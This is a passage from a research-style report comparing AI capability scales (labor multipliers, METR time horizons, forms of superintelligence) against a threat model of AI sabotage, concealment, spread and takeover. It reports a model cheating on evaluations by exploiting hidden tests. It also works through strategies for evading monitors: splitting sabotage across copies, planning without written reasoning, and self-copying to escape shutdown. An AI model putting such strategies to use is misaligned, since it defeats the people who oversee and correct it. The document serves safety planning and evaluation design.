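These figures are rough, particularly for OpenAI, since the bottleneck would probably be worse at high speeds. But they suggest that a 3x AI would reach neither threshold by speed alone, and that even a 10x AI might not reach OpenAI's. An AI could therefore do a large share of a company's research, and have ample opportunity to sabotage that research, before it reaches the company's speed threshold.

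Speed thresholds also tend to be met late. OpenAI calls its speed threshold a "lagging indicator" and treats the superhuman research scientist as the leading indicator. Google's acceleration level applies only after the AI has sped up progress. Anthropic's threshold can apply a little earlier because it also covers the case where the company expects the doubling.

### What researchers propose to measure

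Chan and colleagues argue that no single number captures the automation of AI research, and propose 14 metrics that work best in combination.

| Source of the data | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; comparisons of humans, AI and mixed teams; the share of deliberate sabotage that oversight catches; tests for misalignment; the yearly fall in computing power needed for a given score |
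| Surveys | Researchers' reported use of AI and gains in productivity; how far AI is involved in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; the share of AI-made work that has defects, at each level of oversight; attempts by AI to subvert research |
| The organization | The number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how the company divides its computing power; computing's share of research spending; which actions AI may take without approval |

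Some of these metrics measure how much research AI does, and others measure what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work for people to review, but it can also narrow the gap by giving them better tools and more time. It would be worrying if AI's role in important decisions and the rate of defects rose together, even if neither figure was alarming by itself.

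Many of the metrics have obvious weaknesses. For example, a company whose AI does most of the research might still hire more people because it is growing, so a stable headcount doesn't show that automation has stalled. Chan and colleagues also note that current tests mostly cover software engineering and largely neglect the choice of research ideas, the skill that separates the Automated Coder from the Superhuman AI Researcher.

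Toner and colleagues recommend collecting three kinds of evidence: measures of broad AI capabilities, tests specific to AI research, and signs of automation inside companies. For the third, outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to publish. The workshop's participants were also pessimistic about how far the data would resolve their disagreements. Those with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress toward very advanced AI or a much earlier plateau. Because the two groups made different assumptions about how AI research works, each might be able to explain the same rise in automation as consistent with its own view.

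### Which threat models these levels fit

Research automation is a natural reference point for threat models with a fast takeoff, because it usually causes the takeoff. A company that still needs its human researchers for most decisions is unlikely to go from ordinary progress to superintelligence in a few months. But reaching the level doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30 percent chance that ASI would follow an Automated Coder within a year, and a 60 percent chance that it would follow within three years.

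The levels also suit the sabotage step of the four-step example. An AI can't greatly accelerate research without taking part in it, so a high multiplier implies both skill and access. The multiplier also roughly indicates how much human review each piece of work gets. If the same number of staff produce ten times as much work, each piece gets about a tenth of the human attention it used to, unless people spend more of their time on review. The company could use AI reviewers, but the reviewer might be another copy of the model that planted the fault.

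Sabotage could still begin with AIs well below the 3x level. Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which requires heavy reliance on the AI, extensive access to sensitive assets, and only a "moderate capacity" for autonomous action and subterfuge. An AI that sped up research labor by 50% might meet it if the company gave it enough permissions. It would be reasonable to want safeguards against sabotage working by the time a 3x AI arrives, but waiting until then to start building them would be a mistake.

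The multiplier, like PASTA, is a poor measure of a model's capacity for concealment. Google tests for this separately, and its framework has a lower level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches that level when Google can't rule out that, without further safeguards, the model could significantly undermine human control.

An AI's ability to automate research is an even weaker guide to its persuasiveness and physical power. An AI that designs better training methods may be unable to talk a guard into opening a door, and Google has a separate level for harmful manipulation too. TED-AI would be persuasive, since it matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But both Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project define it by work that people can do remotely, so an AI at that level might control no robots, factories or power stations.

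Anthropic's threshold covers research in energy, robotics and weapons as well as AI. For now the company tests only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess and partly because faster AI progress could quickly lead to the other threats. That possibility is a good reason to watch AI research first, but it is less clear how soon physical power would follow, because factories and robots would still take time to build even if software research sped up.

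## Scales based on the length of tasks

Outsiders can rarely observe how much an AI speeds up a company's research, and even the company has trouble estimating it. The length of the tasks an AI can finish is easier to measure, because testers need only the AI, a set of tasks and people whose work they can time. In 2023 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, used task length to divide AGI into degrees. He called a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task, such as a minute for a one-minute AGI or a year for a one-year AGI.

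"Most tasks" is as open to dispute here as on Google DeepMind's grid, and nobody has measured t for a real system. METR uses a narrower measure, roughly how long software tasks can get before an AI starts to fail at them.

### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its method for estimating time horizons.

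1. METR collects self-contained tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, do the tasks against the clock. The geometric mean of their successful times is the length of the task.
3. The AI attempts each task several times, in a harness and up to a fixed budget.
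4. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones.
5. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is where it crosses 80.

If t is the length of a task, h the 50 percent horizon and p the chance of success, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = k × log₂(h / t).

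The slope k measures how much the AI's chances fall each time the task doubles in length.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, though people often take it to mean that the AI can work by itself for two hours. AI agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The people METR times are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or contractor could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

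### What the 50 percent figure leaves out

A hypothetical model has a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6. At 80 percent reliability, the odds of success are 4 to 1. Since ln 4 is 1.39, the task has to be 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than 16 hours. At 99 percent reliability, the odds are 99 to 1, and the task has to be 7.7 doublings shorter.

| Reliability | Horizon | Chance of 20 successes in a row at that length |
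|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 16 hours | About one in a million |
| 80 percent | 3.2 hours | 1 percent |
| 99 percent | 5 minutes | 82 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 20 seconds | 98 percent |

The row that matters for a threat model depends on the consequences of failure for the AI. If the AI needs only one working fault in a monitoring tool and failed attempts have no consequences, 50 percent reliability is enough, because five independent attempts give it a 97 percent chance of at least one success. An AI that is hiding its aim needs much higher reliability, since one clear slip could lead the staff to investigate or retrain it. Even at 99 percent reliability, it would get through 100 checks without a slip only 37 percent of the time. For a plan that must not fail once, the 5-minute figure is much more relevant than the 16-hour one.

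These calculations treat every attempt as independent, which is only partly true. METR found that on tasks close to the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again therefore helps less than the calculations suggest, but an AI that reliably passes one kind of check can also repeat it more safely than they suggest.

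METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. The horizons are also very sensitive to the assumed curve. In a March 2026 analysis, METR tried a curve on which an AI has at least a 0.5 percent chance of failing, however easy the task. This lowers the invented model's 99 percent horizon from about 5 minutes to 2. If the minimum chance of failing were 1 percent, the model would have no 99 percent horizon.

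### From one hour to a working week

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the time a human expert needs to complete a task strongly predicts whether an AI will succeed at it. METR's explanation was that AI agents usually have the skill for each step but struggle to string many steps together. At the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of about an hour, meaning that it completed about half of the tasks that take human experts that long. The longest horizon of any model had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

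In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the others. The new tasks raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55 percent and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by more than half, although the models themselves had not changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

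| Model | Release | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the others come from the January update. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. Opus 4.6 could do most of the tasks, so the few it failed had a large effect on the estimate. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview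 in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

On November 20, METR published results from a new set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra had expected the longest horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours, and gave only a 20 percent chance that it would exceed 40 hours.

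### How far to trust a horizon

The wide intervals come mainly from the choice of tasks, but the method of analysis also matters. METR found that fitting other reasonable curves would lower the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent and could double their 80 percent horizons. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7, although Anthropic said it had not trained the model on them.

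The standard curve can also give a model a shorter horizon when its results improve. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people only a few minutes. When METR changed all of its failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve no longer had to fit failures on easy tasks, so it could drop more steeply at the long end. If a company had set a threshold at 10 hours, this improvement would have moved the model from above the threshold to below it.

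Task lengths are uncertain too. METR's analysis suggests that one person's completion time falls within about a factor of three of a task's true length in only 80 percent of cases. A more recent pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation tried, which makes the trend firmer evidence than any single horizon. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 changes the estimate of when AI reaches a given task length by only about four months.

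Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always raise difficulty by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that each doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. They found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises fairly steadily at other lengths. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether there is another range between a week and a year where difficulty hardly rises, or one where it rises steeply.

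### Messy work

METR's tasks are much tidier than most jobs. They come with complete instructions, involve no colleagues and have answers that a computer can score. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. Horizons have also grown exponentially in other domains, but from different starting points. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

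Some of the difference probably comes from training, which works best where results are easy to check. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the institute expects of its employees.

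METR's November update included tasks that require judgment. In one, AIs designed new evaluations for METR to use, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, AIs were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good evaluations takes something close to research taste, so an AI with a week-long time horizon on software tasks may still be far from a Superhuman AI Researcher.

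The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates of time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had published on AI use inside their companies. At 80 percent reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's real work and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's. The estimates are projections from another index of AI capability, not METR measurements, so some of the gap could come from the conversion. But METR's own findings on messy work would lead us to expect a large gap.

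A threat model requires an AI's time horizon for the kind of work its steps involve. Planting a fault in a program that has automatic tests resembles METR's tasks, but an AI's horizon for less similar work, such as persuading a suspicious manager to drop an investigation, could be far shorter or, conceivably, longer.

### Cheating on the test

An AI can also pass METR's tasks in ways that METR did not intend. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about tests it was not supposed to see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR concluded that its estimate of the model's horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts.

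Counting a cheating attempt as a failure is sensible for measuring how much useful work an AI can do. But in threat modeling, it lowers the horizon of an AI that breaks into the scoring system, even though the break-in shows some of the hacking ability the AI would need to spread. Counting the attempt as a success isn't right either, because the AI might not be able to do the task honestly. It makes more sense to publish the horizon with cheating attempts counted each way and report the exploits separately.

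An AI that failed long tasks on purpose would get too short a horizon, and extra tasks would not correct it.

### Horizons in the four-step example

Concealment mostly consists of short tasks, such as recognizing a test or giving a plausible reason for an odd piece of code. These tasks require very high reliability, but not a week-long horizon. An AI may also have to plan without writing anything down, because monitors read its chain of thought. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses 37 sets of tests to estimate how long a task Astra can do without written reasoning. This measure is closer to what concealment requires than the usual horizon is. But Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of the sets, so here too the tests are becoming too easy to measure it well.

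A model may be able to carry out sabotage that exceeds its time horizon by splitting the work into shorter tasks and retrying the ones that fail. Suppose that undermining a monitoring project without anyone noticing would take a human expert 80 hours. The invented model with a 16-hour horizon would have about a 20 percent chance of doing it in one go. It could instead split the work into 40 two-hour tasks and leave notes in the company's files for later copies of itself to follow. By the same curve, it would succeed at each task 86 percent of the time. If every task has to work the first time, its chance of finishing all 40 is only about 0.2 percent. But if it can tell when a task has failed, and can try each one up to three times, that chance rises to 89 percent.

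The calculation leaves out a lot, including how hard it is to divide up the project and the details that get lost between copies. It again assumes that attempts are independent. Still, an AI may be able to carry out a plan much longer than its horizon. A company can make splitting harder by limiting what agents can leave for one another, or by making failed attempts risky. The AI can check by itself whether faulty code still runs, but it has to risk getting caught to find out whether a reviewer will spot the fault.

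An AI that can copy itself to one rented server in an hour doesn't need a 1,000-hour time horizon to copy itself to 1,000 servers, because it is only repeating a short task. METR similarly would not count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, since many people could do them in parallel. By contrast, breaking out of a well-defended company might be a long task, because each discovery changes what to try next.

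METR's method hardly covers the last step, because a contest with people trying to stop the AI has no fixed length. The AI's speed and the number of copies also matter, but a time horizon doesn't measure them.

### Converting task length into research acceleration

In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, Greenblatt guessed how his levels would correspond to t-AGI. A 3x AI would be a 4-hour AGI, a 10x AI would be a 2-day AGI, and TED-AI would beat experts given more than a year. He put three question marks after both the 4-hour and 2-day figures.

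The horizons METR measured passed four hours with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and reached about a working week a year later. If a software horizon were the same as t, the leading companies would have had 3x AIs by the end of 2025 and 10x AIs sometime in 2026.

The best evidence on what happened is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the increase. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for doubled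 progress.

This is a speedup of overall progress, so comparing it with Greenblatt's levels requires converting it to a labor multiplier. By his formula, with a 25 percent computing bottleneck, doubling the rate of progress takes a labor multiplier of about 4.3. The ends of METR's range correspond to labor multipliers of about 2x and nearly 8x. Research had clearly sped up, as Greenblatt expected, but AI with a week-long software horizon had not reached the 10x level.

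Greenblatt's guesses could still be right, because t-AGI covers most cognitive tasks, not only software, and today's AIs have shorter horizons on messier work. The comparison is also very rough, because Greenblatt measures acceleration against AI from January 2023, while METR compared 2026 with a period that had already benefited from some AI help. METR also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. For now, converting a measured software horizon directly into a labor multiplier will probably overestimate the multiplier.

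A more direct approach is to measure how much faster people work with a given model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or Anthropic's newer Fable 5, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The pilot used a single task with an easily measured result, and it compared one AI with another, so it doesn't give a labor multiplier in Greenblatt's sense. Trials like this, repeated across many tasks and models, could show how much a longer horizon speeds up work.

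### Is task length the right thing to measure?

Greenblatt had two objections to t-AGI. He wasn't confident that horizon length would be the key variable, and didn't want to build that assumption into the way people discuss capability. He also had no clear sense of what different levels of t-AGI would be like, which level existing AI had reached, or how anyone could measure it even in principle.

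For software tasks of up to about a day, METR's work has largely answered the complaint about measurement. Greenblatt himself used METR's horizons to judge the pace of progress in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). The objection that length isn't the key variable has held up better. If it were, an AI that can finish a week of programming should also be able to design at least one useful evaluation, which probably takes a person less than a week. Poor judgment seems to hold AI back on that task.

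Task length still has advantages over the other scales. "A working week" is as easy for outsiders to understand as a job title, and testers can apply the same unit to a chatbot from 2023 and an agent from 2026. The steady trend also gives people time to prepare. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which is otherwise critical of METR's test, reports that the AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

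If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, a horizon of one working week will grow to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months. METR would struggle to confirm this with its usual method, because timing a person on a year-long task takes a year, during which the horizon would grow about tenfold.

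## Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

An AI resisting shutdown might think faster than the people trying to stop it, outnumber them, or understand things they can't. "Superintelligence" can refer to any of these advantages. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) separates them into speed, collective and quality superintelligence. Each form would help an AI with different steps of a threat model.

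### Bostrom's three forms

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but at least hundreds of times faster. Bostrom's example is a simulated human brain running at 10,000 times normal speed, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing mind or organization across many very general fields. Increasing the world's population by half would not be enough to create one. Bostrom imagines a planet with our technology and a million times as many people. If one person in 10 billion is a Newton or an Einstein, that planet would have about 700,000 of them alive at the same time.

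A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter. No example is known, so Bostrom describes it by analogy, with an intelligence that exceeds humans' by at least as much as humans' exceeds that of chimpanzees or dolphins. He also mentions people who cannot recognize a simple tune. Just as they lack a talent most people have, all humans may lack other useful talents.

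*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to this part of the book, compares speeding up one person with adding more people. One person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at normal speed would find it only a bit sooner than one. The guide suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can do, at least as well. A collective can't always match a fast mind, because extra people are little help when each step depends on the one before.

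### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom argues that any of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to build the other two. He therefore considers them equal in "indirect reach", which includes whatever a system could eventually do by building other systems. They differ in "direct reach", which is what they can do with the abilities they already have. By the same reasoning, if people can eventually build a superintelligence, humanity has the same indirect reach as one, so indirect reach is a poor guide to how dangerous a system is now.

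Suppose an AI thinks 100 times faster than a person. To produce a smarter successor, it needs the equivalent of ten years of thought at human speed, then three months to train the new system. The thinking takes about five weeks, so the whole process takes just over four months. At 10,000 times human speed, the thinking takes nine hours, but the training still takes three months.

A threat model has to specify how long the AI has, as well as which form of superintelligence it needs. An escaped AI with three days before the staff notice has to rely on what it can already do, but an AI that can hide inside the company for a year has time to convert one form of superintelligence into another.

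### What speed helps with

In the four-step example, speed probably helps most when the AI is trying to spread. If a security team takes an hour to respond to an alarm, an AI running at 1,000 times human speed has the equivalent of six weeks to plan its next moves. But its network connection is no faster. Copying a terabyte of model weights at one gigabit per second takes more than two hours, so the team could cut the connection before the first copy finishes.

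The same AI could spend the equivalent of nearly three hours thinking about a question it must answer within ten seconds. That would help it conceal its aim, though it might still not know whether the question is a test. It could also sabotage research by producing faulty work faster than people can review it, but it might have to wait weeks for an experiment to show whether a fault had the intended effect.

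People disagree about how much experiments hold back a fast researcher. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare imaginary AI companies with the same total computing power but different numbers of researchers and amounts of time. They argue that if you expect a company with far fewer researchers and much less time to make much less progress, you should also expect a very large number of automated researchers to make much more. This is a good reason to think speed matters, but extra speed could still help less once researchers are using the available computing power well.

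Physical processes are a bigger obstacle to prevailing. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists limits that apply to any superintelligence. Nobody can simulate living organisms, economies or the weather precisely enough to replace every experiment on them, and those experiments run in real time. Building things also takes time, energy and materials, so an AI that needed a factory would have to wait for it to be built, however fast it could think.

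### What numbers help with

A collective does best on work that it can divide into parts and check separately. An AI looking for weaknesses in 10,000 company networks could assign one copy to each, so having many copies should help it a lot in spreading across networks. Extra copies help less with a single plan whose parts all depend on one another.

Experiments with language models show that the need to coordinate can make a team perform much worse than a single agent. *Silo-Bench* (2026) tested teams of 2 to 100 agents on 30 tasks and compared them with a single agent that had all the information. Teams of two had success rates 15 to 49 percent lower than the single agent's, and on the harder tasks the rates for teams of 50 were 80 to 100 percent lower. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that the effect depends on the task. Teams did up to 81 percent better than a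 single agent on some tasks, but 39 to 70 percent worse on planning tasks where the plan had to satisfy a sequence of constraints.

Better organization can recover some of these losses. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *SquidAgent* that parallel agents often take longer than one agent, because they have to rediscover what their coordinator already knows and reconcile their results. Their system takes these costs into account and finished 2.6 times as fast as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Future AIs may also coordinate better than people do. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI chief executive could talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of managers.

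Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a trap that fools one copy will probably fool the others. If five independent reviewers each miss a flaw in a plan 20 percent of the time, all five will miss it about one time in 3,000. Five copies with identical blind spots will all miss it 20 percent of the time.

Concealing an aim is harder for many copies of an AI than for one. Suppose each copy has a one in 10,000 chance per day of revealing its aim. A single copy has a 96 percent chance of going a year without a slip, but 50,000 copies have less than a 1 percent chance of going even one day without one. The calculation treats slips as independent, and staff might dismiss one slip as a glitch, but more copies still give monitors more evidence to find.

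Some members of a collective might also refuse to cooperate. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others quickly copied the trick. But several agents objected, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott. They were objecting to cheating on a test rather than to a plan to escape, so the experiment is only weak evidence about how a collective with a hidden aim would behave.

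### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

AIs may not need to be superintelligent to defeat humanity. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky argued that AIs no more capable than people could do it by outnumbering us. He assumes that the AIs can do roughly anything a remote worker can and that they coordinate to overthrow humanity, and he leaves why they would want to for later posts.

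His estimate of their number draws on a report by Cotra. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running it takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run the AI for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

which is about 300 million years. The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The estimate depends heavily on how much computing power each copy needs, but Karnofsky considers it only a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, so there might soon be billions. Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, present this as an AI "population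 explosion".

People could try to shut down the AIs' computers, so Karnofsky expects the AIs to mostly behave well until they have servers that are safe from shutdown. They might persuade or threaten people into renting property for them, or make a company's servers appear to be doing ordinary work. He thinks keeping the number of AIs small would not remove the danger, because one escaped AI could hack or rent unused computers and multiply there. Human-level AIs would therefore have to conceal their aim and spread before their numbers could help them prevail.

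### Replies to Karnofsky

*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a reply by a self-described non-specialist, questions whether anyone could manage hundreds of millions of new workers arriving within about a year, and doubts that they would be useful outside sectors that can employ large numbers of knowledge workers. But it accepts that an AI takeover is plausible and considers such large numbers unnecessary for one. The experiments on teams of agents support the doubt about management, at least for today's systems.

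More minds may also achieve little without more equipment. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* attributes about half of productivity growth to investment in capital such as machines and buildings, and only about a tenth to private research and development. Hundreds of millions of AIs without laboratories and factories might therefore produce much less than one would expect from their number. This objection applies more strongly to an AI that has to build an army than to one that only has to disable its opponents' computers.

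Commenters on *Superintelligence 5* disagree about whether more scientists bring more progress. One estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and concluded that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing. Another, who had done experiments on graphene, replied that the easy discoveries were gone and doubted that science could keep up its current pace with as few scientists as it had in the 1700s. If the second commenter is right, a large collective would still make important discoveries, but not in proportion to its size.

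Another objection is that AIs owned by different companies and governments would balance one another. Karnofsky answers that this doesn't help if the AIs coordinate against humans. That is true, but AIs from competing developers might have different aims or report one another, and defenders could use any that remained loyal. His argument gives a good reason to doubt that AI would have to be superintelligent to prevail, but it doesn't show that human-level AI would be enough, because it depends heavily on the AIs all cooperating.

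*The Problem* argues that AI is unlikely to stay near the level of the best human scientists for long. A commenter replied that if human-level AIs existed for several years first, far more capable AI would arrive in a crucially different world. For example, defenders might have used the earlier AIs to improve computer security.

### What quality helps with

A quality superintelligence would have an advantage at every step. It might recognize tests from clues that no evaluator has noticed, plant faults that reviewers can't understand, and break into networks in ways that nobody has thought to block. Bostrom thinks that some problems can't be solved by any number of ordinary minds, because their parts depend on one another too closely to solve separately. He suggests that strategy may include such problems, which would matter most when the AI is trying to prevail.

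A superintelligence would still need access and information. Even a brilliant plan to take over a power grid is useless to an AI that can't reach the grid's computers, and an AI can't work out a password from facts that don't determine it.

Quality is hard to use as a capability prerequisite, mainly because nobody can specify it well enough to test. "As far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees" doesn't describe any particular task. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, suggested asking whether an AI could come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had. Passing this test would be impressive evidence of original thought, but an AI that passed might still be bad at deceiving people. Testers would also have to keep a century of later physics out of its training data.

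A test limited to problems that people can already solve might miss new abilities. Genewein and colleagues suggest contests between AIs as one alternative, since people already rate chess programs this way. But a contest ranks AIs in only one game, and Genewein and colleagues consider measuring general ability above the human level an unsolved problem.

They also discuss the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis that AI trained mainly on human ideas can't form fundamentally new concepts. For example, a model trained only on writing from before Newton seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. If the hypothesis is correct, individual AIs might stay near human level while large groups of them become superintelligent. A safety team that waited for signs of a new kind of intelligence could then miss a dangerous collective.

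### Google DeepMind's higher bar

Genewein and colleagues define ASI as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually all tasks. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. An ASI would reliably do better in a tenth of the time or less. The 2010 limit prevents the experts from building an ASI and asking it for the answer.

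Twenty thousand experts working for ten years do 200,000 years of work. To match them within one year, an AI developer would need at least 200,000 copies of an expert-level AI working at human speed, or 20,000 copies at ten times human speed. If the copies spent half their effort on coordination, the developer would need twice as many. Adding copies might never be enough for problems that can't be divided among them. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would easily provide the labor if they were all experts, but they would meet the definition only if they worked together well enough.

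The definition is much clearer than "far smarter than humans", but nobody could run the comparison in practice. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that people might not recognize an ASI, especially if they gave it only mundane tasks.

They also list six advantages that digital minds have over biological ones, and all six grow with more computing power. The last column below shows how these advantages apply to the four-step example.

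| Advantage | What it allows | How it could help a misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Taking in several books in seconds | Sabotage: reading a company's whole code base to find a good place for a fault |
| Internal processing speed | Thinking faster, or exploring more ideas at once | Spread: planning ahead of the security team |
| Working memory and memorization | Keeping far more information available than a person can | Conceal: keeping a false story consistent |
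| Independence from particular hardware | Moving to another computer, potentially while running | Spread: leaving a machine before staff switch it off |
| Lossless replication | Copying a system with everything it has learned | Prevail: restoring itself from a hidden backup |
| Sharing of experience | Passing lessons directly between copies | Prevail: teaching every copy how one of them got past a defense |

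Because these advantages grow with computing power, a trained model can become more dangerous when its developer buys more chips, even if it gets no better at any single task.

### One word for several levels

On Google DeepMind's original grid, Morris and colleagues set a much lower bar, since an ASI only has to outperform every individual human, not a group. Genewein and colleagues go lower still in one remark, where they allow that an AI no better than human experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence too. They place it between their own definitions of AGI and ASI. (The AI Futures Project's definition of ASI, by contrast, is based on how far the AI's skill exceeds that of the best humans.)

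| Meaning of "superintelligence" | What the AI has to do | Could it prevail? |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues' ASI | Outperform every individual human | A single copy might lose to a well-organized team |
| Speed superintelligence | Think like a human, at least hundreds of times faster | It could outpace people online, but would have to wait for physical processes |
| Collective superintelligence | Vastly outperform every existing organization | Probably, if it stayed coordinated and kept its computers |
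| Quality superintelligence | Be smarter than humans in kind | Probably, but nobody can say in advance how |
| Genewein and colleagues' ASI | Outperform tens of thousands of experts, in a tenth of the time | Probably against one company, less certainly against many governments with AI of their own |

The first and last definitions both come from Google DeepMind, and Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe co-authored both papers. Suppose a law required companies to install a tested emergency shutdown system before running an ASI. Under the lower definition, a company would need the system before running an AI better than every human hacker and every human AI researcher. Under the higher one, it could run that AI without one until the AI outperformed an organization the size of a large corporation.

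## Stating cost, speed and number of copies with a level

The number of chips a company owns can determine whether its AI counts as a collective superintelligence, and lower levels depend on resources too. A claim that an AI "can" do something is therefore incomplete without a statement of the resources allowed, including the number of attempts.

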